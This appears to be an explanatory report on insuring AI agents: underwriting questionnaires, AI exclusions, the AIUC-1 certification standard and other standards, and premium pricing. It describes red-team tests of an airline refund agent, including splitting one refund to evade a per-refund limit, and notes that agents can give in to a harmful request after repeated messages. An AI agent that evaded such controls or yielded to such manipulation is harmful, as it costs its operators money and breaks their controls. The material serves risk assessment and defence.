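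For AI agents, Trout and colleagues suggest checking whether staff know safeguards such as the "rule of two". Under this rule, an agent should have at most two of three powers: reading untrusted input, seeing private data, and communicating externally or making important internal changes. An airline's refund agent that reads passengers' messages, looks up their bookings and sends them money has all three. Requiring staff to approve each payment and message would make it much harder for a malicious passenger to use the agent against the airline.

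### How an answer changes the offer

*The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, a guide for policyholders by the law firm Fenwick, reports that insurers have declined to insure AI risks, raised premiums, asked for more information and excluded particular AI liabilities.

Suppose an accountancy firm pays $100,000 a year for a policy with a $5 million limit, and now uses AI to prepare tax returns. If a qualified accountant checks every return, the underwriter might renew on the same terms. If staff check only one return in ten, the underwriter might charge $120,000, or keep the old price and cap cover for AI losses at $500,000. If an agent files returns by itself and nobody keeps logs, the underwriter might exclude AI losses or decline to renew.

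Suppose an AI error affects 300 clients and costs the firm $2 million. With the higher premium, the insurer pays the whole amount, less any deductible. With the cap it pays $500,000, and with the exclusion it pays nothing. The firm would probably have done better to pay the extra $20,000, but the insurer may not have offered that option.

A vague answer can count against the customer. Arjun Rohilla, of the broker Paragon, told a Law Society conference that insurers want clear answers about AI use, not words like "experimenting", the Law Gazette reported. Eloise Butterworth, of the consultancy HiveRisk, thinks insurers will worry more about firms that claim to have banned AI, because their staff probably use it anyway without safeguards.

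Even a clear answer may not help the underwriter much. Suppose the safer and riskier vendors from the earlier example, with expected losses of $50,000 and $150,000 a year, are equally common, and that 95% of the safer vendors and 85% of the riskier ones have a written AI policy. A vendor that answers yes then has an average expected loss of about $97,000, barely below the $100,000 average for all vendors, while one that answers no has an average of $125,000. The underwriter can use the answer to identify a few bad risks, but needs to know whether staff follow the policy to separate the rest.

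### What a false answer costs

If a customer answers a question wrongly, the insurer may refuse a claim or rescind the policy, cancelling it from the start. The customer normally gets its premium back but loses all cover, even for losses unrelated to the wrong answer.

In July 2022, Travelers sued International Control Services, an American electronics manufacturer, in federal court in Illinois to rescind its cyber insurance policy. The company had stated in its application that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, such as a code sent to a phone. It then suffered a ransomware attack. Travelers alleged that the company used this protection only for its firewall, and that the insurer would not have issued the policy had it known. The two sides agreed to rescind the policy the following month, so the court never ruled on the allegations.

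AI questions are harder to answer accurately. An investigator can check whether a server required a second proof of identity on a given day, but it is less clear what counts as human "review" of an AI system's work, or which decisions are "important". So an honest company could easily give an answer that its insurer later disputes. Law360's article advises companies to agree on a definition of AI with the insurer, consult every department, state what they couldn't find out about vendors' systems, and date their answers.

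Answers to insurers' questions soon become outdated, so their dates matter. Molyneux reports in *AI is now a question on your PII proposal form* that short declarations are becoming common, with a full form typically completed every three years. Trout and colleagues want insurers to supplement yearly forms with repeated testing.

In England, a firm applying for insurance has a duty of fair presentation. Marsh's form explains that the firm must disclose any material circumstance that it knows or ought to know, including what a reasonable search would have revealed. A firm whose managers declare that nobody uses AI may therefore breach this duty if a few questions to staff would have shown otherwise.

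Under the Insurance Act 2015, the penalty for a wrong answer depends on what the insurer would have done with the right one, unless the breach was deliberate or reckless. If the insurer would have charged a premium of £50,000 instead of £40,000, it can reduce a £300,000 claim by a fifth, to £240,000. If it would have added an AI exclusion, it can treat the policy as containing one. If it would have declined the business, it can void the policy but must return the premium.

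Solicitors have more protection because their regulator's minimum terms stop insurers from voiding compulsory cover or reducing a claim over a wrong answer, although an insurer may be able to recover money from the people responsible.

### How much underwriters know about their customers

Trout and colleagues suggest that underwriters are too confident in their customers' AI risk management. They report that nearly half of surveyed Lloyd's underwriters consider it adequate, while only one in five businesses has a mature model for governing autonomous agents.

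The Lloyd's figure comes from the Lloyd's Market Association's 2025 opinion survey, in which underwriters gave 94% of the responses. In 45% of responses, the underwriter judged that customers' controls reduced the risk to an acceptable level in most cases, and in another 37%, that they were adequate to reduce the risk of a severe loss. In the remaining 18%, the underwriter judged the controls inadequate. "Nearly half" counts only the first group, so the comparison understates the underwriters' confidence.

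Deloitte's *The State of AI in the Enterprise* found that 21% of companies had a mature model for governing AI agents, and that 74% planned to deploy agents within two years. The survey, conducted in August and September 2025, covered 3,235 senior leaders in 24 countries, split equally between IT and other business roles. It targeted organisations on the leading edge of AI.

The difference between the two percentages doesn't measure underwriters' overconfidence, because the Lloyd's survey covered AI of every kind, including self-driving cars, while Deloitte's figure concerns only agents. A company could have good controls on the AI that drafts its documents and still admit that it isn't ready for agents.

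The Lloyd's survey itself contains better evidence of overconfidence. In a scenario about professionals whose AI gives clients bad advice, 89% of respondents considered the existing controls adequate. But 33% didn't know whether customers were testing their AI properly, so at least 22% considered the controls adequate without knowing whether the testing was. The percentages are rough because there were so few responses, but they fit the respondents' own complaint about how little they know.

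### From silent coverage to exclusions

Silent coverage can leave the insurer carrying a risk it hasn't charged for, and the customer may have to go to court to find out whether it is covered. Something similar happened with cyber attacks. According to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, companies argued successfully that their traditional policies covered the losses because nothing in them excluded cyber. Insurers then excluded it and sold separate cyber policies.

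The Insurance Services Office, part of the data company Verisk, writes standard wording for US insurers. Its new endorsements, which took effect in January 2026, let insurers exclude generative AI from commercial general liability policies. These policies mainly cover injuries and property damage, and some other harms such as defamation. Their definition of generative AI includes any system that learns from data and can create content or responses. Trout and colleagues note that this definition does not distinguish a chatbot that writes text from an agent that takes actions.

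These endorsements don't change a customer's professional, D&O or cyber policies. Chubb's guide also suggests that, even without these endorsements, general liability insurance would rarely cover a financial loss from bad AI advice.

W.R. Berkley, a large US insurer, has gone further with an "absolute" exclusion for any use, deployment or development of AI, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* from Big I, the US association of independent insurance agents. Insure Your Agent reports that the exclusion applies to D&O, E&O and fiduciary policies. If an accountant used AI to draft one paragraph of a report and made an unrelated mistake elsewhere, the insurer could argue that wording this broad excludes the whole claim. Trout and colleagues list Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance among other insurers with their own exclusions,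 and Ross reports that AIG and Great American have also asked regulators for permission to limit AI liability.

CSIS cites a report by The Information, published on April 23, 2026, that US state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI from corporate policies. The figure doesn't measure how many policies exclude AI, because an insurer with an approved exclusion may use it for every customer, a few or none. It also largely leaves out surplus lines insurers, which take unusual risks and generally don't need approval for their wording. Some of them were using AI exclusions before the standard ones appeared.

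The use of AI exclusions seems to vary by type of insurance. Testudo's George Lewin-Smith predicted that 95% of carriers would immediately adopt the new general liability exclusions, but Testudo stands to gain customers if they do. Cyber insurers have mostly avoided AI exclusions so far. Insurance Insider found that they were not yet widespread in lawyers' professional liability policies, although brokers had seen some sweeping ones and expected more.

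A customer can lose cover without noticing. Fenwick warns that insurers are narrowing cyber, technology E&O, D&O and employment policies separately, so a loss may end up covered by none of them. The change may be in a definition or an application question instead of a clause labelled an AI exclusion. Chubb recommends asking the broker to show how every policy would respond to at least three AI incidents.

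### Can a governance audit remove an exclusion?

An audit could help a company persuade an underwriter to leave out an optional exclusion or restore part of the cover. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, lawyers at Slaughter and May, describe endorsements that restore AI cover under specific conditions. An accountancy firm might regain cover for AI-prepared tax returns provided a qualified accountant checks each one. An auditor could confirm that the firm has such a procedure and usually follows it. After a loss, though, the insurer would want to know whether an accountant checked the return in question, so the firm would also need records of each check.

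There is little evidence of how often this works. Insurers don't appear to publish terms promising to remove an exclusion after a successful audit. Chubb's checklist for risk managers includes the question "What level of board oversight and governance evidence improves underwriting outcomes?", so each customer has to ask its own insurer. Sneider's website claims that companies with poor documentation pay 15–20% more at renewal, while well-documented ones pay the same or less. State of AI credits this to S&P Global Ratings and Forrester but names no report, so the figure is unreliable. Molyneux, whose company sells AI for property transactions and would benefit if insurers rewarded good governance, warns that no tool can guarantee insurability or a lower premium.

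How much an audit helps depends on why the insurer wants the exclusion. If it doubts the customer's controls, a good audit addresses that concern. If it fears that one faulty model could cause losses for hundreds of customers at once, evidence about a single customer's governance won't help much. The underwriter may also have no discretion, for instance if the reinsurer insists on the exclusion.

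Auditors can also face claims over the AI models they certify. Chubb's guide includes a case in which an outside firm certifies a model that later causes harm, and the claim falls on the firm's professional liability insurance. Auditors therefore have reason to limit in their contracts who may rely on their findings, and an insurer would need to check that the contract allows it to rely on them.

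If the exclusion stays, the company can buy a separate AI policy. PYMNTS, citing The Information, reports that premiums range from a few hundred to several hundred thousand dollars a year. The company may then need to show its audit to a second insurer, which will find the report easier to use if the auditor followed a published standard.

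## Certification standards for AI agents

Insurers can choose from four main published standards for AI agents, according to Trout and colleagues. AIUC-1, from the startup AIUC, is the most closely tied to insurance. The others are ISO 42001 from the International Organization for Standardization, the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and STAR for AI from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group.

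### What AIUC-1 requires

In July 2026 AIUC responded to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. Its *Response to Consultation* lists all 51 requirements in the July 15 release of AIUC's standard for AI agents, grouped into six areas. Six of the requirements call for outside experts to test the agent at least every three months.

| Area | Requirements | Examples | Outside tests |
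|---|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Limit the agent's access to data; keep customers' data separate | None |
| Security | 10 | Detect malicious input; keep the agent out of unauthorised systems | 1 |
| Safety | 12 | Prevent harmful answers and answers outside the agent's job | 3 |
| Reliability | 4 | Prevent invented answers; restrict the agent's use of tools | 2 |
| Accountability | 15 | Keep logs; plan for failures; decide who approves changes | None |
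| Society | 2 | Guard against use in cyber attacks or for weapons of mass destruction | None |

Each requirement has one or more controls, the specific measures that an auditor checks. According to *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, Limebear's guide on ElevenLabs' website, there are 130 controls, 65 mandatory and 65 optional. The requirements also depend on what the agent can do, so some apply to voice agents but not to text agents.

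The optional parts include a system that flags high-risk outputs for a person to review and a way for users to interrupt the agent. A vendor can earn a certificate without either, so an underwriter who wants one of them has to ask about it separately.

Vendors must supply evidence about their operations, legal and governance policies, and technical safeguards, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from Fin, which sells customer-service agents. An airline might show its plan for handling a data breach, its policy on keeping passengers' data, and the settings that limit what its agent can look up.

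Documents alone can satisfy some AIUC-1 requirements, so the cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser advises buyers in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* to look closely at the safety and society areas. The criticism fits the society area well because the main evidence there is test results from the foundation model's developer, but it fits the safety area less well because three requirements there call for outside tests.

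Trout and colleagues describe AIUC-1 as performance-based: an agent must reach certain scores in standard tests to earn a certificate. They compare this to measuring a car's braking distance instead of checking that it has brakes. But the July text of the standard doesn't give the scores. For hallucinations, it requires quarterly tests by qualified outsiders, with records of the results and fixes, but sets no acceptable rate of false answers. Limebear says that certification produces pass and fail rates for each category of risk, and that the vendor receives a report with a full breakdown. An underwriter would need both that report and the pass marks.

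### From the first audit to the yearly renewal

Certification typically takes four to eight weeks, according to Limebear. The process starts with choosing which product to certify and looking for gaps in its safeguards and policies. The vendor fills the gaps, and AIUC then runs thousands of simulated attacks on the agent. An outside auditor examines all the evidence and writes a report, which AIUC reviews before issuing the certificate.

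The vendor chooses its auditor from firms that AIUC has accredited, so AIUC is involved in every stage. Zeltser names Schellman as the first accredited firm. Sensiba (2026), a US accounting firm, announced its full accreditation on November 4. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* also advertises the certification.

A certificate lasts 12 months. AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter, and an auditor re-examines the technical and legal controls after a year.

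### How the standard deals with an unauthorised refund

Requirement D003 covers tool calls, the requests an agent sends to other systems, such as a payment system. The vendor must stop the agent from using its tools to take unauthorised actions, see restricted information or make decisions outside its intended scope. D004 requires outside experts to test whether the agent can still do these things. AIUC illustrates both requirements with an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund, which is also a risk for the airline in the earlier examples.

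The airline starts by restricting the agent to approved tools (D003.1). It might let the agent look up a booking and refund the card used to pay for it, and have the payment system reject any other request. It then sets limits (D003.2), say $500 per refund and 200 refunds a day, with larger refunds going to staff. It also logs every tool call (D003.3). AIUC makes human approval for sensitive actions (D003.4) optional, and in this example the airline leaves it out.

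Suppose a tester makes 300 attempts to get around these controls and 12 succeed, all in the same way. The tester poses as a passenger with a $900 ticket and persuades the agent to send two refunds of $450. Each is below the limit, so the payment system accepts both. The tester reports that the limit applies to each refund when it should apply to each booking.

To fix this, the airline makes the payment system add up all the refunds on a booking and reject any that would take the total above $500. The tester repeats the 12 successful attempts and tries 88 variations, and all 100 fail. Up to about 3% of similar attacks could still succeed (at 95% confidence), but the original fault is gone. The tester tries again three months later, partly because the airline may have changed the agent in the meantime.

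The auditor needs a record of all this. myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing of tool calls*, which reproduces an earlier version of D004, says the test report must cover the risks tested, the method, the findings and the timetable for fixes. In AIUC's own example, the report also records the pass criteria, the risk remaining after the fix and the level that should trigger a monitoring alarm.

For an underwriter, the limits may be more useful than the test score. If the payment system enforces them, the agent can't refund more than $100,000 a day, however badly it behaves. This caps severity, which is usually harder to estimate than frequency. But the July text requires limits and sets no maximum for them. An airline that allowed refunds of $50,000 could receive the same certificate, so the underwriter has to see the settings.

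The underwriter should also ask for the first set of test results. Sensiba explains that, before certification, vendors fix the vulnerabilities that testers find. This makes the agents safer, but an agent that failed 12 tests at first and one that failed none can end up with identical certificates. The agent that failed 12 probably has more undiscovered faults than the other.

### What a certificate leaves out

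Fin points out that a certificate normally covers particular products rather than the whole company. Zeltser notes that the standard doesn't define an AI agent, so vendors can choose what to submit for certification, and with which tools and data. Suppose the airline has an agent certified when it only answers questions, and later lets it issue refunds. The airline could still display the certificate, although nobody has tested the agent's handling of refunds, where it is most likely to lose money. Zeltser recommends finding out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered.

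AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that a provider's certificate does not by itself show that a customer has configured and controlled its own system properly. A software company might certify an agent with a $500 refund limit, and an airline using the agent might raise the limit to $5,000. AIUC also said that certification does not guarantee safety or relieve the customer of responsibility. These admissions are notable because AIUC sells certificates, but they also support its case for testing each customer's own system.

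The certificate may also be out of date. According to Zeltser, it reflects only the annual audit, so a buyer has to request the latest quarterly results separately. An underwriter should request them too, especially if the agent's model has changed since the audit.

### Coding agents and the July 2026 release

Two requirements in the July release mainly concern agents that write software. Each is listed last in its area, which suggests that both are recent additions.

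The first, A008, concerns passwords and other secrets. A programmer might paste a database password into a request, and the agent might copy it into the code it writes, where anyone who can read the code can use it. The vendor is expected to detect secrets in what users type, keep them out of the code the agent produces, and securely store any the agent needs.

The second, B010, concerns security flaws in the code itself. The agent should use safe methods by default for common tasks such as logging users in or searching a database. It should also avoid risky software packages (ready-made code that programmers download). One suggested check is that a recommended package exists and isn't an imitation with a name similar to that of a popular one.

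Neither requirement has its own outside test, unlike D003, whose controls are tested under D004. The general security tests might reveal insecure code, and a vendor that lists insecure code among its high-risk outputs must have outsiders test for it. Otherwise, an underwriter may learn that a coding agent has safeguards but not how often it writes vulnerable code. These two requirements also would not stop an agent from deleting a customer's database, a risk covered by the tool controls in D003.

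AIUC revises the standard every quarter. Its first update of 2026 merged the requirements on approving system changes and on transparency reports into other requirements. Another version was due in October under the quarterly schedule, so a certificate issued in late 2026 may refer to a newer version than July's.

### Who has a certificate

At least three systems have AIUC-1 certificates. One is ElevenLabs' platform for voice agents, and another is the agent that Immobiliare.it, an Italian property website, built on that platform to answer inquiries around the clock. Limebear says setting up the tests took less than two hours of engineering time. The third system belongs to BlackLine, a maker of accounting software. Bramwell (2026), in *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*, reported in November that the company called itself the first "agentic financial operations platform" with a certificate.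 ElevenLabs likewise calls itself the first voice AI company to earn one. Vendors can still claim to be first in fairly broad categories, so adoption is probably at an early stage.

AIUC-1 may soon spread faster. Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) and AIUC launched a joint certification in October. *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) explains that it combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, the AICPA's widely used review of how a company protects data. SOC 2 doesn't cover risks specific to agents, such as hallucinations, but many software companies already pay for it and might add AIUC-1 to the same audit.

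### How the other standards compare

The table draws mainly on Trout and colleagues' comparison of all four standards. AIUC employs Trout and three of the co-authors, but the paper discloses this conflict and describes some of AIUC-1's disadvantages. Zeltser, who is more sceptical of AIUC-1, gives a similar account of ISO 42001 and the NIST framework.

| | AIUC-1 | ISO 42001 | NIST framework | STAR for AI |
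|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the certificate covers | A particular agent or product | An organisation's management of AI | No certificate | Controls on systems built on language models |
| Performance | Quarterly tests with pass marks | Testing required, no pass marks | Testing recommended, no pass marks | Testing required, no pass marks |
| Technical detail | High | Low | Moderate | High |
| Revisions | Every quarter | Probably every five years | Every few years | Not known |
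| Who may audit | Firms that AIUC accredits | Accredited certification bodies | Nobody, as it is guidance | Auditors, using the Alliance's guidelines |

ISO 42001 covers an organisation's management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews through which it controls its AI. An airline could meet the standard even if its agent often made mistakes, provided it had a proper process for finding and handling them. But the standard applies to all machine learning, so one certificate could cover the airline's fare-setting model and staff-scheduling software as well as its refund agent. Zeltser suggests checking whether a vendor has both ISO 42001 and AIUC-1, because ISO 42001 concerns the management and AIUC-1 the agent.

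STAR for AI is as detailed as AIUC-1 but focuses on cybersecurity. It uses a list of controls called the AI Controls Matrix, which also covers an organisation's own procedures. For example, the first control in the Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* requires organisations to have audit policies and review them at least once a year.

The standards differ most clearly on hallucinations. Suppose the airline's agent tells passengers about a refund for bereaved families that doesn't exist.

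AIUC-1 addresses this risk by requiring safeguards against false answers (D001) and the quarterly tests (D002). Trout and colleagues mention filters that check whether the source documents support an answer, and citations that let the passenger check it too. But the July text gives many of its safeguards only as examples, so two certified agents may have quite different ones.

The generative AI supplement to NIST's framework covers hallucinations, which it calls "confabulation", and recommends ways to measure and reduce them. The airline is free to ignore these recommendations. The AI Controls Matrix has no control specifically for hallucinations. Its general control on checking outputs would apply to the false refund policy, but it doesn't prescribe how to prevent such errors.

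ISO 42001 requires a company to define and document how it checks that its AI systems work, but it doesn't mention hallucinations. If an airline's procedure called for staff to read 20 of its AI agent's answers a month, and they did so, an auditor might find little to object to. The agent could still invent refund policies for months before anybody noticed.

An advantage of ISO 42001's generality is that it needs less frequent revision. Trout and colleagues argue that a standard for agents must either change as quickly as the technology or remain too abstract to give much guidance. They concede that AIUC-1's detail makes it more rigid and burdensome, and "something of a moving target". Frequent revision also makes certificates harder for insurers to compare, because those issued in January and October may reflect different requirements.

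### A quicker decision

The simplest use of a standard is to save underwriters time. An underwriter with 40 applications from vendors of customer-service agents could start with the certified vendors and ask the others for more information. An audit also produces many of the documents that an insurer would otherwise request. Cyber underwriters already use the Critical Security Controls, a list of safeguards from the Center for Internet Security, to decide what to check. Trout and colleagues think that a standard for agents could serve the same purpose, and that reinsurers might eventually make certification a minimum requirement for cover.

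The drawback of a pass mark is that it discards information. Suppose an agent passes if it wrongly approves no more than 2% of refund requests, and three airlines each handle 100,000 requests a year and lose $150 on each wrong refund. Their agents have error rates of 0.1%, 1.9% and 2.1%, so their expected annual losses are $15,000, $285,000 and $315,000. Only the third agent fails, though it is almost as good as the second, whose expected loss is 19 times the first's. An underwriter can avoid misjudging these agents by reading the test results, but that takes up some of the time the certificate saved.

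### A condition of the policy

An insurer can also make cover depend on a valid certificate, which gives it grounds to refuse a claim if the customer lets its certification lapse. Trout and colleagues think this protection would let insurers agree policies faster. They compare it to cyber insurance, where lapsed or misrepresented certification to ISO 27001, an information security standard, can lead to disputes over coverage.

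AIUC-1's quarterly tests could cause similar disputes. Suppose the airline's certificate runs from January to December, and its policy requires "valid AIUC-1 certification". The June test is delayed until late July, and in early July the agent reveals a passenger's passport number to a stranger. The airline points out that its certificate expires in December. The insurer replies that a certificate remains valid only if the agent is tested at least every three months, which is how Fin explains the rule. The airline might add that the late test had nothing to do with the leak.

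If AIUC adds a requirement in a July revision, the airline may also not know whether its policy requires it to comply immediately or only at its next audit.

The insurer can prevent most of these arguments when it writes the policy. It can name the version of the standard, set a deadline and a grace period for each retest, and state whether it may refuse a claim that the lapse did not cause. It also needs to say what happens if the airline changes the agent between tests.

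### Evidence of reasonable care

If an AI agent harms someone who then sues, the court may have to decide whether the company using the agent took reasonable care. It is hard to predict what courts will expect of such companies, and a single ruling could raise the legal risk of many policyholders at once. Trout and colleagues argue that a widely used standard would make rulings more predictable, because it would direct judges and juries to the precautions a reasonable company should have considered.

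But they expect US courts almost never to treat a certificate as decisive by itself. To judge negligence, a court weighs the cost of a further precaution against its benefit, a test known as the Hand formula. A company is negligent if it omitted a precaution for which

cost of the precaution < reduction in the probability of harm × size of the harm

Suppose the airline's agent has a 5% chance each year of leaking passengers' details, which would cause $2 million of harm. Having staff approve sensitive requests would cost $40,000 a year and cut the chance to 1%. This would reduce the expected harm by $80,000 a year, twice the cost, so a court could find the airline negligent for not doing it. Human approval is optional under AIUC-1, so the airline could be found negligent even with a valid certificate.

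Courts may also prefer other standards. In cybersecurity cases, US courts rarely refer to ISO 27001 and usually turn to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, apparently because it is free, public and written by a government body. Trout and colleagues expect NIST's AI framework to have the same advantage over ISO 42001. That would be inconvenient for insurers, because companies cannot be certified against the NIST framework. AIUC-1 and STAR for AI both map their controls to it, which should help a certified company argue that it followed NIST's recommendations.

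Legislators could give certificates more weight. They could create a legal defence for companies that hold one, or license private bodies to verify AI products and have courts presume that the developer of an approved product took due care. But a law could lock in a standard that is easy to game or has little to do with risk, which would give careless companies a defence.

Without such a law, an audit's records will probably matter more in court than the certificate. Test reports and logs can help an insurer show that its customer looked for problems and fixed them, but they can also help the other side. If a March report showed that strangers could talk the agent into revealing passengers' details, and the airline still hadn't fixed the fault when details leaked in June, the report would be strong evidence against the airline.

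## Turning test results into a premium

Audits and certificates can help an underwriter choose which AI agents to insure, but somebody still has to set the price. Trout and colleagues propose this formula:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

The first three terms give the expected loss. They split frequency into how much the customer uses the agent (exposure) and how likely each use is to cause a loss (probability). The next three adjust the result for factors not included in the expected loss.

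| Term | What it measures | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | The cost of a loss | Past incidents, with red teaming for the worst cases |
| Probability | The chance of a loss each time the agent is used | Performance evaluations, until there are enough claims |
| Exposure | How much the customer uses the agent | Telemetry, meaning data that a running system records automatically |
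| System | The agent's design and safeguards | Audits and the underwriter's questions |
| Sector | How costly errors are in the customer's industry | Mostly judgement |
| Accumulation | The risk that one cause produces losses for many policyholders at once | Mostly judgement |

Insurers can borrow some severity estimates from incidents that didn't involve AI. A chatbot that copies a copyrighted text creates much the same legal risk as an employee who does so. Besides red teaming, Trout and colleagues recommend chaos testing, in which testers break part of a system to see whether the fault spreads. For example, testers might make one agent send false data to several others.

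Probability is harder to estimate, and a performance evaluation helps only if it resembles real use. Trout and colleagues note that an agent may refuse a harmful request at first but give in by the tenth message, so a test of single questions could understate the risk of long conversations.

### A $300,000 premium

Suppose a bank wants liability insurance for an AI agent that handles one million customer conversations a year. Testers find that the agent fails in one conversation in 1,000. The underwriter assumes that one failure in 100 leads to a claim and that the average claim costs $20,000.

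- One million conversations produce 1,000 failures.
- The failures produce 10 claims.
- The claims cost $200,000, which is the expected loss.

The underwriter then multiplies the figure by 0.8 for the agent's good safeguards, by 1.25 because errors in banking are expensive, and by 1.2 because many other policyholders use the same foundation model. Together these raise it to $240,000. If the margin is 20% of the premium, the premium is $240,000 ÷ 0.8, or $300,000.

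The test supplies only the failure rate. The number of conversations comes from the bank's records, and the underwriter has to estimate everything else.

Suppose the bank improves the agent, and a new test finds one failure in 2,000 conversations. If nothing else changes, the premium falls to $150,000. But the bank may have fixed mainly harmless failures that never led to claims, such as giving the wrong opening hours for a branch. If one in 50 of the remaining failures leads to a claim, the bank still faces 10 claims a year, even though the agent fails 500 times instead of 1,000, and the premium should stay at $300,000. The test result wouldn't reveal this, because the testers don't measure how many failures lead to claims.

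If the agent fails 20 times in 20,000 test conversations, the true failure rate is probably between 0.06% and 0.15%, which puts the premium between about $180,000 and $460,000. Testing ten times as many conversations would narrow that range considerably, but it would not narrow the estimate of how many failures lead to claims. If that could be anywhere from one in 300 to one in 30, the premium could be anywhere from $100,000 to $1 million. At the assumed rate of one in 100, an insurer would have to follow about 1,000 real failures to see 10 claims.

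Red teaming could change the estimate of $20,000 per claim. Suppose 99 claims in 100 cost $10,000, and the other costs $1 million because the agent reveals thousands of customers' records. The average is about $20,000, and half of it comes from the rare large claim. If the red team confirms that the bank's systems never give the agent more than one customer's records at a time, the underwriter might rule out the large claim and charge about $150,000. If the red team instead spends a week trying to get the records and fails, the underwriter should probably reduce the premium by less.

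### The missing expenses

The formula has no term for expenses such as brokers' commissions, salaries, taxes and the cost of handling claims. Trout and colleagues call it schematic, so they may intend the profit margin to cover these too.

The standard formula does include them. Werner and Modlin, in a textbook for the Casualty Actuarial Society, a professional body for actuaries, give it as follows:

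premium = (expected losses + fixed costs) ÷ (1 − variable costs − profit)

Variable costs and profit are calculated as percentages of the premium. In the textbook's example, a policy has $180 of expected losses, including the cost of handling claims, and $20 of fixed costs. Variable costs take 15% of the premium and profit takes 5%, so the remaining 80% must cover the $200. The insurer therefore charges $200 ÷ 0.8, or $250.

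Suppose the bank's insurer has $30,000 of fixed costs, mainly for assessing the agent, and variable costs of 15% of the premium. If the 20% margin has to cover the variable costs and leave 5% for profit, the premium is $337,500. If the insurer wants the full 20% as profit, the same test results lead to a premium of about $415,000.

*Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026) describes a simulated insurer that multiplies expected losses by 2.95 to cover those losses, extreme losses, expenses and the cost of capital. A 20% margin alone would require a multiplier of only 1.25. The 2.95 is a simulation setting, not a market price, but it illustrates how much of a premium can depend on factors other than the test result.

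### Charging by usage

Every line of insurance needs a unit of exposure. Werner and Modlin list the usual ones, including a car insured for a year, a company's payroll for workers' compensation, and the number of lawyers or accountants for professional liability. For AI, insurers typically use the policyholder's size or revenue. Trout and colleagues consider these measures crude, because a large company may use AI only to summarise a few documents, while a small one may run agents that deal with all its customers.

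They would prefer to measure usage directly, for example by counting requests to the model or the amount of text it processes. They compare this to commercial vehicle insurance, where in-vehicle devices record how people drive. If premiums depended on usage, light users would no longer subsidise heavy ones, so insurance could become affordable for small deployments.

The bank's premium of $300,000 for one million conversations works out at 30 cents each. If the agent handles 1.5 million, the insurer could charge another $150,000 at the end of the year. Insurers already do something similar for large businesses whose exposure is hard to track. Werner and Modlin describe a policy priced on property value, where a 20% rise in value during the year raises the whole premium by 20%.

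A premium based on separate counts of the bank agent's conversations and transfers would probably work better than one based on how much text the agent processes. Longer answers add text without necessarily adding risk, and letting the agent transfer money raises the risk sharply even if the amount of text stays the same.

The companies that supply foundation models and cloud computing already have much of this information. Trout and colleagues suggest that these suppliers could tell insurers how often an agent makes payments or changes other systems, whether the customer has switched on the supplier's content filter, and how often that filter blocks a request. Aggregated data on the agent's answers could also show that a customer-support agent had begun giving financial advice. They propose this mostly for later, and expect insurers to rely on frequent audits in the near term.

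Insurers should carefully choose the unit they use to calculate premiums, because it is hard to change. Werner and Modlin describe pressure to replace payroll with hours worked for the medical part of workers' compensation, because payroll made unionised companies with higher wages look riskier than they were. Hours worked made intuitive sense, but insurers kept payroll and adjusted other parts of the pricing, partly because they worried about the transition.

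### Rating schedules

A rating schedule converts a list of features into a score or a price adjustment. Trout and colleagues use the Fire Suppression Rating Schedule, which US property insurers use to judge how well a community can fight fires, as their template for AI. It comes from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which is unrelated to the organisation behind ISO 42001.

According to ISO's *Fire Suppression Rating Schedule (FSRS) Overview*, a community can score up to 105.5 points. The fire department accounts for 50, the water supply for 40 and emergency communications for 10. The other 5.5 are extra points for fire prevention, public education and fire investigation. ISO's staff check details such as whether the fire department tests its pumps and how many hydrants are within 1,000 feet of chosen locations.

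The score then becomes a class from 1 (best) to 10. The Texas Department of Insurance explains that 90 points or more earn class 1, 80 to 89.99 earn class 2, and so on down to class 10. Most home and business insurers use the class in their premiums, but each decides from its own experience how much the class should affect the price. In Texas, an official reviews proposed scores before ISO publishes them.

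Suppose a town earns 45 of the 50 points for its fire department, 22 of the 40 for water, 9 for communications and 2 for prevention. The total is 78, which would put it in class 3. But as ISO's *Items Considered in the FSRS* explains, a good fire department is less effective without enough water, so ISO lowers the total when the two scores differ. If it deducts more than eight points, the town falls to class 4.

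Trout and colleagues imagine a similar score for AI agents, based on how current the safeguards are, how good the monitoring is, how the agent performed in stress tests and how well the organisation governs it. A deduction for uneven scores would be useful here too, because a bank could earn full marks for logging everything its agent does but prevent few losses if nobody reads the logs.

An insurer also learns little about an individual building from its fire class, since most properties in a town share the same one. Verisk, ISO's parent company, now sells a second score that adds features of the property, according to its *Unlocking Precision in Fire Protection Assessment*. A score for AI would likewise have to cover the customer's own agent as well as the foundation model.

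Verisk can check the fire schedule against decades of fire claims, a big advantage over AI scores, which have no comparable record yet. It reports a proven statistical correlation between better fire classes and lower property losses (Verisk, 2019), though it has an interest in saying so because it sells the classes.

Insurers can also adjust a price feature by feature, which is called schedule rating. Werner and Modlin show a workers' compensation schedule that raises or lowers the price by up to 15% each for an employer's safety organisation and its hiring and training. The limits for three other categories are no higher, and the total adjustment cannot exceed 25% in either direction. Underwriters often have to use their judgement, but US states generally require insurers to apply the schedule consistently.

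The bank's factor of 0.8 could come from a schedule like this. The underwriter might take off 15% because the bank's systems limit what the agent can do and 10% because staff approve large transactions, then add 5% because the logs are incomplete.

Underwriters can mistakenly count the same safeguard twice. If testers measured the agent's failure rate with its output filter switched on, that rate already reflects the filter, and a further discount for the filter would make the premium too low. Werner and Modlin warn about the same mistake with safety programmes that have already reduced a customer's past claims. A discount is easier to justify for something the test didn't measure, such as staff who can shut the agent down within minutes.

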